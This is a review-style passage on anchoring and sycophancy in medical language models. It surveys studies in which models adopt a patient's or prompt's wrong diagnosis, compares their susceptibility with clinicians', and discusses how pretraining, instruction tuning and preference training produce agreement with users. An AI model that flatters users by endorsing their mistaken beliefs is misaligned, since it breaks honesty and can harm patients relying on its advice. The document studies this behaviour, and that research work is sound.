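Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, combined an outside suggestion with a developing case. They turned the 1,273 exam questions from BiasMedQA into consultations, with GPT-4o-mini playing the patient. In the biased version, the patient believed a wrong answer from the start, emphasized the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest, but left nothing out. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model picked one of four answers.

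| Model | Ordinary patient | Biased patient | Share of errors that matched the patient's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 46.7% |

The other four models that Zuo and colleagues compared lost between 8.5 and 25.8 points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the patient's wrong diagnosis in about 61% of all cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 16%. If Gemini's errors with ordinary patients were random, a third of them would have matched that diagnosis, or 9% of all cases. The rise of 7 points equals the accuracy Gemini lost, so the biased patients seem to have switched some of its right answers to their own diagnosis without increasing its other errors.

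The true rise is probably a little smaller because Zuo and colleagues gave the patient the most plausible of the three wrong answers. A model would choose that answer more than a third of the time even without encouragement.

This experiment can't separate anchoring from sycophancy, because the person with the wrong belief is also the user. Zuo and colleagues think both may contribute. They also accept that their patient, who never wavers and speaks in textbook terms, is more extreme than most real patients. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and the two most accurate, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, lost the least accuracy. The accuracy of a seventh model, o1-mini, which OpenAI built for step-by-step reasoning, fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. However, *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* reached a less hopeful conclusion about reasoning from BiasMedQA.

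### Looser uses of the word

Some studies identify anchoring by reading a model's written reasoning. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer questions about the real notes of 24 patients with prostate cancer and explain its reasoning. Two reviewers found errors in 23.1% of 822 answers and sorted the first faulty step in each flawed answer into one of nine types. Anchoring was most common when GPT-4 had to recommend treatment, and it was among the errors that reviewers most often linked to potentially harmful advice.

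The reviewers recorded anchoring when a step was inaccurate because of "emphasis on a single piece of information". This is broader than the definition used here, since the information need not come early or from outside, and it requires a judgement about why the model went wrong. Kenaston and colleagues never removed the piece of information to see whether the answer changed. The reviewers agreed closely, but they shared a rubric, so their agreement does not show that anchoring caused the errors. Three other models usually detected that an answer contained an error but did not reliably identify its type. The study therefore offers good evidence that GPT-4 made harmful errors with real notes, and much weaker evidence that anchoring produced them. No clinicians answered the same questions for comparison.

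Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) use "anchoring" still more broadly in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, where "narrative anchoring" means that a model's answer changes with how someone tells the story, even though the clinical facts stay the same. They had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who speaks through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models scored an average of 63.5% with the clinician's voice, 54.6% with the financially strained patient's and 53.1% with the other patient's.

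In one of their examples, a dementia case, the clinical version has "no hallucinations", while in the third version the patient talks of not seeing phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version. When given the patient's version, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, apparently because they mistook the patient's denial for a symptom.

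This is a serious failure to understand the patient, but it does not show anchoring, because nobody gave the models an initial value or a suggested diagnosis for their answers to stay too close to. The cause is also uncertain, because the patients' versions were more than twice as long and usually contained extra details, although Singh and colleagues found that these differences explained little of the gap. In 84 of the retellings by patients under financial strain, the full original case followed the patient's story, and the models still scored 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice.

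*SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, 2026) tested three small Qwen models on the same retellings. Its main measure is the share of cases in which a model answers at least one version correctly and at least one incorrectly. The lowest figure was 31.67%. A model that guessed at random among four options would score 56%, so the measure reflects general instability as well as any influence of the patient's voice. Neither study shows how a model would treat a prior report, which a radiologist writes in the clinical voice that these models handle best.

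### What correct context adds

Correct context should help a model for the same reason that it helps radiologists. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with the written reports of 301 patients who later had surgery, which established the true diagnosis. Three models received the radiologist's findings, then the findings with the patient's main complaint or history, and finally the laboratory results as well. Adding up the three models' correct diagnoses gives:

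| Information supplied | Liver | Lung | Breast | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 67.0% | 72.5% | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Findings and history | 71.0% | 74.6% | 65.4% | 70.1% |
| Findings, history and laboratory results | 74.6% | 70.7% | 64.8% | 69.9% |

Results improved steadily for the liver cases, rose and fell for the lung cases, and barely changed for the breast cases. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Earlier studies cited in the paper found clear gains from adding the history, but several of them used published quiz cases, whose writers choose a history that helps readers reach the diagnosis. For the liver and lung patients in this study, the history included only the main complaint.

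The findings may also have already contained some of the history. Radiologists wrote them during ordinary work, presumably with the request in front of them, and the bronchiolitis experiment showed that a history can change which features a radiologist reports. If so, providing the history separately gives a model less new information than is assumed in the comparison.

Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, varied only the prompt's description of where the cases came from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the histories and image descriptions of 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* and gave a first diagnosis and two alternatives for each. The first prompt gave no setting. The second correctly stated that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases and unusual presentations are more likely. The third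 falsely stated that the patients were seen in a primary care clinic.

| What the prompt told the model | First diagnosis correct | Any of the three correct |
|---|---|---|
| No setting | 57.8% | 64.9% |
| Quiz for radiologists | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| Primary care clinic | 52.8% | 59.9% |

Fukushima and colleagues suggest that the model may be using something like Bayes' rule. Both changes went in the direction the rule predicts, towards rare diseases in a quiz and common ones in a clinic. The study did not collect probabilities, so it is unknown whether the model shifted by the right amount. The improvement in the first diagnosis was also small enough to be due to chance. Besides describing the cases, the quiz prompt stated that the model's goal was to answer correctly.

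When all three diagnoses were counted, the model got 17 more cases right with the true setting and 16 fewer with the false one. A doctor who believed that these patients had come to a primary care clinic should also have put the common diseases first, and would have lost marks for it. Even so, the model's loss would have looked like bias in a study that included only the false setting.

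## Comparing clinicians and models on the same cases

The tests described so far gave people and models different cases, so we can't use them to judge which follows misleading context more. A few researchers have compared the two more directly on written cases. In the most thorough comparison, one added detail misled models about three times as often as clinicians. The size of that gap depends heavily on which cases are used, and nobody seems to have run a similar comparison with radiologists and X-rays.

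### What a fair comparison needs

Clinicians and models should answer the same cases, each in two versions that differ only in the misleading detail. They should also be about equally accurate without the detail, since a weaker reader has more reason to follow the context. Matching accuracy is difficult with images. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, vision-language models gave the correct diagnosis 10.6% of the time without clinical context and 24.0% of the time with it.

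Finally, the added detail must not change the correct answer. This is the hardest condition to meet, because a detail that brings a disease to mind usually also makes that disease more likely. The random numbers that Branch and colleagues showed to radiologists avoid this problem because they carry no information about the film. Changing only the order of the facts also avoids it.

### ChatGPT and Dutch residents

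Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, took five published experiments in which misleading information had lowered the accuracy of 265 Dutch residents (doctors in specialist training). They gave ChatGPT the same cases, 50 times each. These are the shares of correct diagnoses without and with the misleading element:

| Misleading element | Residents | ChatGPT 4.0 |
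|---|---|---|
| Distracting finding at the end of the case | 54% → 44% | 58% → 34% |
| Distracting finding at the start of the case | 54% → 39% | 58% → 25% |
| Aggressive or distrustful patient, first experiment | 64% → 54% | 67% → 50% |
| Aggressive or distrustful patient, second experiment | 51% → 41% | 63% → 50% |
| Similar-looking case judged beforehand | 55% → 39% | 75% → 75% |
| Web page on a similar disease judged beforehand | 70% → 56% | 50% → 50% |

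The first two rows come closest to a fair comparison, because the residents and ChatGPT were about equally accurate without the distracting finding. With it, ChatGPT's accuracy fell more than twice as far as the residents'. Schmidt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two patterns, but that doesn't show they are the same. The five experiments used only 42 cases in total, so each percentage is based on few cases.

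Following the distracting finding was less clearly a mistake. In one case, the researchers took a real patient with stomach cancer and added long-term use of anti-inflammatory painkillers and a father who had had a stomach ulcer. Both additions make an ulcer more likely, but the answer key still listed the original patient's cancer. The effect of position is easier to interpret, because moving the same finding from the end to the start should change nothing. The move lowered the residents' score by 5 points and ChatGPT's by 9. An older version, ChatGPT 3.5, scored 33% with the finding in either position.

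In the last two rows, the residents were misled and ChatGPT wasn't. ChatGPT's answers stayed the same even when the researchers told it to keep the earlier cases in mind. But models did lose accuracy in BiasMedQA when they were told that they had recently diagnosed a similar patient with a particular disease. The wrong answer was in that prompt, whereas ChatGPT would have had to carry it over from an earlier case, as the residents apparently did.

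### Ten biases and 500 imaginary clinicians

A month later, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) reported in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* that models' biases could be larger than those of practising clinicians. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, they wrote two versions of a short case for each of ten biases and had GPT-4 answer as 500 different clinicians, varying their specialty, experience, gender and location.

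GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery 75% of the time when the case gave the survival rate, and 12% of the time when it gave the equivalent death rate. The difference was 63 points, compared with 34 points among doctors in earlier studies, but those doctors answered a similar scenario, so this isn't a matched comparison. The 500 personas also aren't equivalent to 500 doctors, because none of their characteristics made a significant difference and their answers were close to 500 repeats from one reader.

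The test closest to anchoring changed the order of the facts. GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis every time when the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it began with chronic lung disease. That difference is hard to defend when the facts are the same, though Petrova gives no figure for doctors.

GPT-4 also did better than doctors usually do at using the prevalence of a disease to interpret a screening test. It got the probability right 94% of the time in one version and 93% in the other. Gemini 1.0 Pro's biases differed from GPT-4's. It showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and some of its biases ran in the opposite direction to people's. If models simply copied biases from human text, we would expect these two to have more similar biases, since both were trained on so much of it.

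### One detail added to 21 cases

Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (2026), report a much better controlled comparison from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. The researchers wrote 100 cases typical of general practice and urgent care. Each case had a most probable diagnosis and a lure, a plausible but less probable diagnosis suggested by one added detail, such as a trip, a job or an illness in the family. The reader chose the most probable of four diagnoses, which were the same with and without the detail.

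Forty-seven clinicians, eight of them medical students, each answered 24 questions drawn from 21 of the cases, half of them with the detail. Twenty-two models answered both versions of all 100 cases. Three of these, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were the strongest models available to the researchers in June 2026. On the 21 shared cases, the results were:

| | Lure chosen without the detail | Lure chosen with the detail | Correct without the detail | Correct with the detail |
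|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

Without the detail, the clinicians and models had similar accuracy, which has not been the case in any X-ray test. With it, the clinicians got wrong at least 37% of the cases they would otherwise have got right, and the models at least 86% (61% for the three strongest). These are the closest figures we have to a switch-to-wrong rate for people and models on the same cases.

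The detail also affected the two groups' errors differently: it seems to have confused some clinicians generally, but drawn the models to the lure. Among clinicians, the lure replaced about 82% of the correct answers lost, and other wrong diagnoses replaced the rest. Among the models, other wrong diagnoses fell from 7.7% to 2.7%.

### What the interaction term measures

The detail raised lure choices by about 26 percentage points among clinicians and about 83.5 among models. The difference between these two rises, the difference in differences, is 57.6 points. Nadkarni and Omar also fitted a regression:

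log odds of choosing the lure = constant + a × model + b × detail + c × (model × detail) + case effect + reader effect

Here "model" is 1 for a model and 0 for a clinician, and "detail" is 1 when the detail is present. The coefficient b is the detail's effect on clinicians, and the interaction term c is its extra effect on models. Converted from logarithms to odds ratios, b is 77 and c is 67.

The detail multiplied the odds of choosing the lure by 77 for a typical clinician on a typical case, and by 67 times that for a typical model. This doesn't mean that it misled models 67 times as often, because odds ratios become very large when a rate starts near zero, as both did here. In the raw totals, the detail multiplied the odds by about 19 for clinicians and 400 for models, a ratio of about 20. The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret.

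The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 50.2 to 65.2 points, but this is too narrow for predicting the gap on new cases because Nadkarni and Omar repeatedly resampled the clinicians and models while keeping the same 21 cases. The models chose the lure more often than the clinicians in all 21, so the direction of the gap is secure, but its size could be very different with another 21 cases.

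### The cases that clinicians did not see

The models' answers to the full set of 100 cases suggest that it would. The 20 models in the main panel chose the lure 23.1% of the time without the detail and 57.9% with it, a rise of 35 points. Every case counts equally in these averages, so we can work out the results for the 79 cases that the clinicians never saw:

| | 21 shared cases | Other 79 cases |
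|---|---|---|
| Main panel of 20 models, without → with the detail | 1.6% → 88.7% | 28.8% → 49.7% |
| Rise | 87 points | 21 points |
| Three strongest models, without → with the detail | 0.1% → 59.4% | 28.6% → 48.4% |
| Rise | 59 points | 20 points |

The detail had about four times as much effect on the main panel in the shared cases as in the others. Even if clinicians had ignored it in the other 79 cases, the gap between clinicians and models in those cases would have been about 21 points, far below 57.6. The researchers fixed the set of 21 before collecting their data, which should have kept them from picking the cases on which models did worst, but the 21 are still unrepresentative of the 100.

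The other 79 cases also raise doubts about the answer key. When these cases contained no misleading detail, the main panel gave the intended answer to only about 54% of them. The cases may be harder, or some of their intended answers may be debatable. We would need clinicians' answers to the same cases to find out.

### Is malaria the wrong answer?

In the study's example, a 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and muscle aches for five days. The intended answer is an upper respiratory tract infection. The added detail, that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, is meant to prompt a wrong diagnosis of malaria.

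That detail is strong evidence, because in a country without local malaria almost every malaria patient has recently travelled, while very few people with a cold have just been to Nigeria. A respiratory infection could still be more likely, especially with a cough, but a doctor should test this man for malaria promptly. Choosing malaria, if it is a mistake at all, is a much smaller one than choosing a diagnosis that the travel history hardly affects.

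Nadkarni and Omar argue that their comparison doesn't depend on how common each disease is in a particular place, because only the detail changes between versions. Their argument holds for measuring whether the detail changes people's answers. But whether the answers should change depends on how common the diseases are among patients with that detail.

They also support the answer key by pointing out that clinicians chose the intended answer 86.3% of the time when the detail was absent. With the detail present, the figure was 54.6%, still about twice the share who chose the lure, so the clinicians' answers give the key some support. Physicians on the study team had also removed cases in which the detail plausibly made the lure the best answer. A better check would be to have independent specialists estimate the probability of each diagnosis with the detail present.

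Some readers may have chosen the lure because it was dangerous to miss. When the researchers told the main panel to avoid missing rare or serious diagnoses, it chose the lure 48.1% of the time even without the detail. An instruction to prioritise common causes had the opposite effect. Caution seems to have had little influence on the clinicians. They chose the lure 157 times when the detail was present, and the recorded reason was ruling out something serious in only two of those cases. They had "anchored on a case detail" in 96 and judged the lure most probable in 52.

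The two groups probably judged the cases less differently than the percentages suggest, because a single choice, as in MC-CXR, doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose that estimates of the lure's probability vary around each group's average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that clinicians and models choose the lure when their estimate is above 50%. Clinicians would then choose it 27.8% of the time if their average estimate were about 41%, and models would choose it 84.9% of the time if theirs were about 65%, so a 24-point difference in average estimates could produce the 57-point difference in answers.

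### Which clinicians, and which models

All 22 models chose the lure more often than the clinicians did on average, with rates ranging from 53.6% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for the small open model Gemma 4 26B. The clinicians' rates also varied widely by specialty. Twelve family doctors chose the lure 4.9% of the time, while 11 participants from less common specialties chose it 49.2% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5.5.

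The family doctors were also right 98.6% of the time without the detail, closest to the three strongest models' 99.1%. Comparing groups of similar accuracy therefore widens the gap, because the clinicians' figure drops from 27.8% to 4.9% while the models' stays at 59.4%. This is only suggestive, because the groups are tiny and the researchers recruited them in different ways. Family doctors also see these complaints every day and know better than most specialists how rarely the cause is unusual.

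Nadkarni and Omar turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models because some of the 22 had no such mode. The clinicians also answered quickly. With the detail present, they took a median of 9 seconds when they chose correctly and 12 seconds when they chose the lure. The study therefore provides less evidence about doctors or models that take more time over a patient.

*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B with their reasoning versions, and its results suggest that reasoning may not help much against these biases. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten scenarios and compared their answers with 2,507 responses from physicians. One model reduced six of the ten biases, but its recommendations were inflexible. The biases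 that persisted across models included hindsight bias and Occam's razor, the preference for a single explanation.

The researchers measured inflexibility by Shannon entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers vary more. They measured bias by how much the answers differed between two versions of a scenario. A model that always makes the same recommendation will therefore appear unbiased, just as the version of LLaVA-Med that answered "yes" to every X-ray question would appear unaffected by misleading text. A fair test also needs cases in which new information should change the answer. The models' answers differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios, but this doesn't show which were better.

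None of these studies shows how often clinicians or models make errors in practice. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises a 2026 editorial in which Rodman and Zwaan make this point. Cases written to lead a reader into an error show that the error is possible, but such cases may be rare in everyday medicine.

### Nobody has compared radiologists and VLMs this way

No published study appears to have given radiologists and vision-language models the same images with the same misleading histories. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five models on dental cases. The models' accuracy fell when a prompt suggested a wrong diagnosis, and fell further, to 35.5%, when the prompt attributed that diagnosis to a specialist. Gemini was the most accurate model when the prompt wasn't misleading, but it had one of the largest declines.

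Lotfinia and colleagues made the closest comparison with radiologists, but they changed the images instead of the text. They covered the part of the X-ray that contained the evidence for a finding and counted how many correct answers changed. The models that used the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7% of their correct answers, while one radiologist changed 38.4% and another 13.3%. The models' rates fell between those of the two radiologists, but the models were considerably less accurate. Two radiologists whose rates differ by a factor of almost three are too few to show what is typical, and readers with similar rates can still interpret images very differently.

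*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* provides a precedent for the radiologists' half of a matched experiment. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the clinical history, and with and without an AI prediction. Without the prediction, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable, but this relationship reversed when radiologists saw both. A matched experiment should therefore not show radiologists the models' answers.

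### How to run the missing experiment

The experiment could use 300 chest X-rays, half of which show pneumonia. A CT scan taken soon afterwards, not the original report, should establish the correct answer. Thirty radiologists would each read 100 of the X-rays twice, at least several months apart, and the models would read all 300 in every condition. For each X-ray, the reader would give the probability of pneumonia and then a yes-or-no answer.

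| Session | What the radiologist receives | Films per radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| First | Film alone | 100 |
| Second | Film with a true indication | 60 |
| Second | Film with a false indication | 20 |
| Second | Film with a request that gives no clinical details | 20 |

The indications would suggest either pneumonia or a healthy patient. Rotating them among the radiologists would ensure that no group of films always came with false indications. The request without details would control for answers that change on rereading or merely because text is present. The radiologists and the model should also be told the setting, since Fukushima and colleagues found that a model's accuracy varied with its assumption about where the patients came from.

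Readers would learn in advance that a quarter of the clinical indications are false, and that this is equally likely for films with and without pneumonia. Bayes' rule then determines how far an indication should move them. One that suggests pneumonia accompanies 75% of the films with pneumonia and 25% of the rest, so it should multiply the odds by 3. The weight that a reader gives it is

text weight = log(odds with the indication / odds from the film alone) / log 3

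Suppose a reader puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% from the film alone. If the indication suggests pneumonia, the correct answer is 43%, which is a weight of 1. An answer of 69% is a weight of 2, meaning the reader gave the indication twice the influence it deserved. An average weight above 1 over many films would be anchoring, for a radiologist or a model. The calculation starts from each reader's own view of the film, so it partly corrects for differences in skill.

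It wouldn't completely correct for them, because a weak reader may be overconfident about what the film shows. The researchers could also blur the films they show radiologists until the radiologists' accuracy matched a model's. They should check whether the same films and indications mislead both groups, because two groups with the same average weight are less alike if they make errors on different films.

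The number of radiologists depends on how small a difference the experiment has to detect. Suppose that false indications overturn 15% of radiologists' correct answers and 30% of a model's, while the request without details overturns 5% of each. The difference in differences is 15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of initially correct readings needed in each condition is

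(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.15² ≈ 151

A model that read just over half of the 300 films correctly would supply enough films. Repeated runs on the same film would make the model's answers more precise but wouldn't count as extra films.

The study needs more readings from radiologists because one person's readings tend to resemble each other. If radiologists get 80% of films right, each will supply about 16 usable readings with a false indication. A correlation of 0.1 between those readings multiplies the number of readings needed by 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5, to about 378, which would take 24 radiologists. Recruiting 30 allows for dropouts and for similarities between readings of the same film. At a minute per film, each radiologist would spend about three hours and 20 minutes.

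Telling radiologists that a quarter of the indications are false would probably make them more suspicious than they are at work. Researchers could measure the warning's effect by giving a second group the same films without it, but the correct weight for that group to give the indications would depend on how reliable they had found requests to be in their own hospitals.

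## Tracing where a model's anchoring comes from

Even if radiologists and models overweighted an indication equally, the models might not have learned this from people. Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, warn that models could inherit and even amplify doctors' biases. They suggest several causes, including training labels that reflect clinicians' assumptions, training that rewards agreement, and the way a model bases each part of its answer on what came before. Their article is a commentary and doesn't test any of these. Of these causes, only the labels would pass on a radiologist's own errors of judgement.

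### Four possible causes

A model inherits anchoring in the most literal sense when it imitates radiologists who anchor. If radiologists give too much weight to the clinical history, their reports reflect that bias, and a model trained to predict those reports learns it. This kind of anchoring should start in pretraining, and it should shrink if developers train the same model on text by people who did not anchor.

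A model could also learn, correctly, that the text it receives is usually reliable. Most prior reports are right, and people who write exam questions rarely mention a trip abroad unless it matters to the diagnosis. A model trained on such text would follow a misleading detail even if the writers had never anchored. This might be why one added detail misled models about three times as often as clinicians, since imitation alone would not make models worse than the people they imitate.

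The anchoring may instead come from training that rewarded the model for agreeing with users. If so, it should appear only after that stage of training, and it should be worst when the user states the wrong diagnosis as their own view.

Finally, the cause could be attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words to predict the next one. If attention makes any word or number in the prompt more likely to appear in the answer, even a random number should pull the model's estimate toward it, and its source should not matter.

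These causes can operate together. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) defines a measure that could separate learned trust in text from the pull of any number at all. Researchers ask for an estimate after a high anchor and again after a low one, and calculate

anchoring index = log(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / log(high anchor / low anchor)

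The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimates move in full proportion to it. Suppose the anchors are 10 and 1,000. If they appear informative, the model estimates 20 and 500, for an index of 0.70. If they come from a slot machine, it estimates 50 and 200, for an index of 0.30. The difference, 0.40, is the model's "source selectivity". The 0.30 is the effect of anchors that the model should ignore.

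### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning. The researchers took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on the instruction data its developers had originally used and on the other model's data. OLMo's data was Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5's was Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They repeated all four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and so produced 12 models. To reduce computation, they trained only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

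They then scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, a manager decides what share of a resource to allocate, and the biased version first asks whether the share should be more than, say, 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answer shifted in the direction the bias predicts.

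Each model's 32 scores form a pattern, and Itzhak and colleagues asked which models had similar patterns:

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The silhouette score is near 0 when the groups overlap completely and 1 when they are perfectly separate. Only grouping by pretrained model scored significantly better than chance. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, and conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

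The models do group by pretraining, but only loosely. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data. When Itzhak and colleagues used a separate score for each scenario, grouping by instruction data also beat chance, but grouping by pretrained model still worked better.

The scores for anchoring alone were:

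| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 | 0.15 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 | 0.18 |

Anchoring again varied with the pretrained model rather than the instruction dataset. It averaged 0.06 for OLMo and 0.17 for T5, while the models tuned on each instruction dataset averaged 0.115. The random seed also mattered a lot. Of the three T5 models tuned on Tulu-2, two had the highest scores of all and the third showed no anchoring. With only six runs per pretrained model, a difference as large as the one between OLMo and T5 would arise by chance about one time in 12.

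### What the swap leaves open

OLMo and T5 were pretrained on different text, but they also differ in size, architecture and pretraining task, and any of these could make their biases differ. The experiment therefore shows at which stage the difference arises, but not whether biased human writing caused it. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in size and design, so architecture is a less likely explanation for that result, but they still differ in more than their training text. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining the same model on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

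Comparing patterns also can't detect a change that all the models share. If both instruction datasets made every model anchor more by the same amount, the distances between the models wouldn't change, and tuning would seem to have had no effect.

Something like this may have happened with another bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. On a measure of this bias, OLMo scored 0.00 and T5 0.03 before tuning, and 0.53 and 0.39 after their developers' original tuning. But the low initial scores could just mean that the models could hardly answer questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the untuned OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0%, about what guessing would give. Tuning might have created the bias or made the models competent enough to show one they already had.

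### Before and after tuning

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared models before and after tuning directly. They gave five pairs of models multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as an answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant but true fact, or a wrong answer that the model had apparently given earlier. They counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the cue's answer:

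| Model family | Switches before tuning | Switches after tuning (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5,580 | 3,680 |

These counts probably exaggerate the difference, because an untuned model has fewer right answers to lose and is worse at following an instruction to reply with one letter. For OLMo 2, however, Gupta and colleagues also calculated the share of right answers that switched, which rose from 5.3% before tuning to 57.7% after instruction tuning. Qwen2.5 is the exception among the five models because it followed cues from the start. This might be because its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

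Their conclusion, that tuning largely shapes this susceptibility, seems to contradict Itzhak and colleagues. Both could be right, since tuning might make nearly all models follow cues while pretraining might determine how the models differ. Earlier research was also divided. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which instruction tuning introduced biases and another in which ChatGPT no longer showed some of the biases found in earlier GPT models.

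Counting switched answers also misses smaller effects. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on some number before each of 100 factual questions. The models chose among nine numerical answers. Owusu and colleagues measured how far the number moved the average answer, weighted by the probability the model gave each option, compared with a prompt that had Xs in place of the number. As a share of the range of options, the shifts were:

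| Model | Low number | High number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before tuning | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama 3.1, after tuning | −6.3% | +2.3% |
| Qwen2.5, before tuning | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5, after tuning | −14.1% | +20.2% |

Tuning widened the gap between the low and high numbers by 12% for Llama and 39% for Qwen, so most of the effect existed before tuning. The untuned Llama is the same model that switched only 11 answers in the other study. A shift of 4% is usually too small to change which answer ranks first.

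Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, ran versions of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment on six small models without instruction tuning, including GPT-2. The models' average estimates were typically about 7 percentage points higher when the prompt contained 65 than when it contained 10. The difference in the original experiment was 20 points, but its participants answered a different question.

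A model could produce the same 7-point shift in its average answer without adjusting an estimate, by putting an extra 13% of its probability on the exact number in the prompt and leaving the relative probabilities of its other answers unchanged. Such a model would occasionally repeat the anchor itself, whereas people who anchor typically answer somewhere between the anchor and the truth.

Random numbers therefore anchor models before any tuning, while models seem to learn to adopt someone else's answer mostly during tuning. A misleading prior report is more like someone else's answer than a random number, so tuning probably matters more for the errors that concern radiologists.

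### Rewards for agreement

Preference training usually follows instruction tuning. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developers train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This process trains the assistant to agree if the people comparing answers prefer agreement.

According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined preference data from Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on these preferences sometimes led models to agree with users even when that meant being less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

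A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. In the standard theory of preference training,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (odds that raters prefer agreement)^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the training penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, and β is 0.1. The odds of agreeing then rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to agree with a wrong diagnosis 20% of the time would now do so about 94% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this limit.

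*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) credits Shapira and colleagues with a formal account of this amplification, in which agreement already tends to accompany high reward and training strengthens the link. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that researchers often can't tell whether the learned reward, the optimisation method or the combination is responsible for the amplification.

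This would be a kind of inheritance, but from raters who prefer answers that agree with them, most of whom have no experience reading X-rays. Preference training also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 had none and OLMo 2 was already switching 57.7% of its right answers before that stage began.

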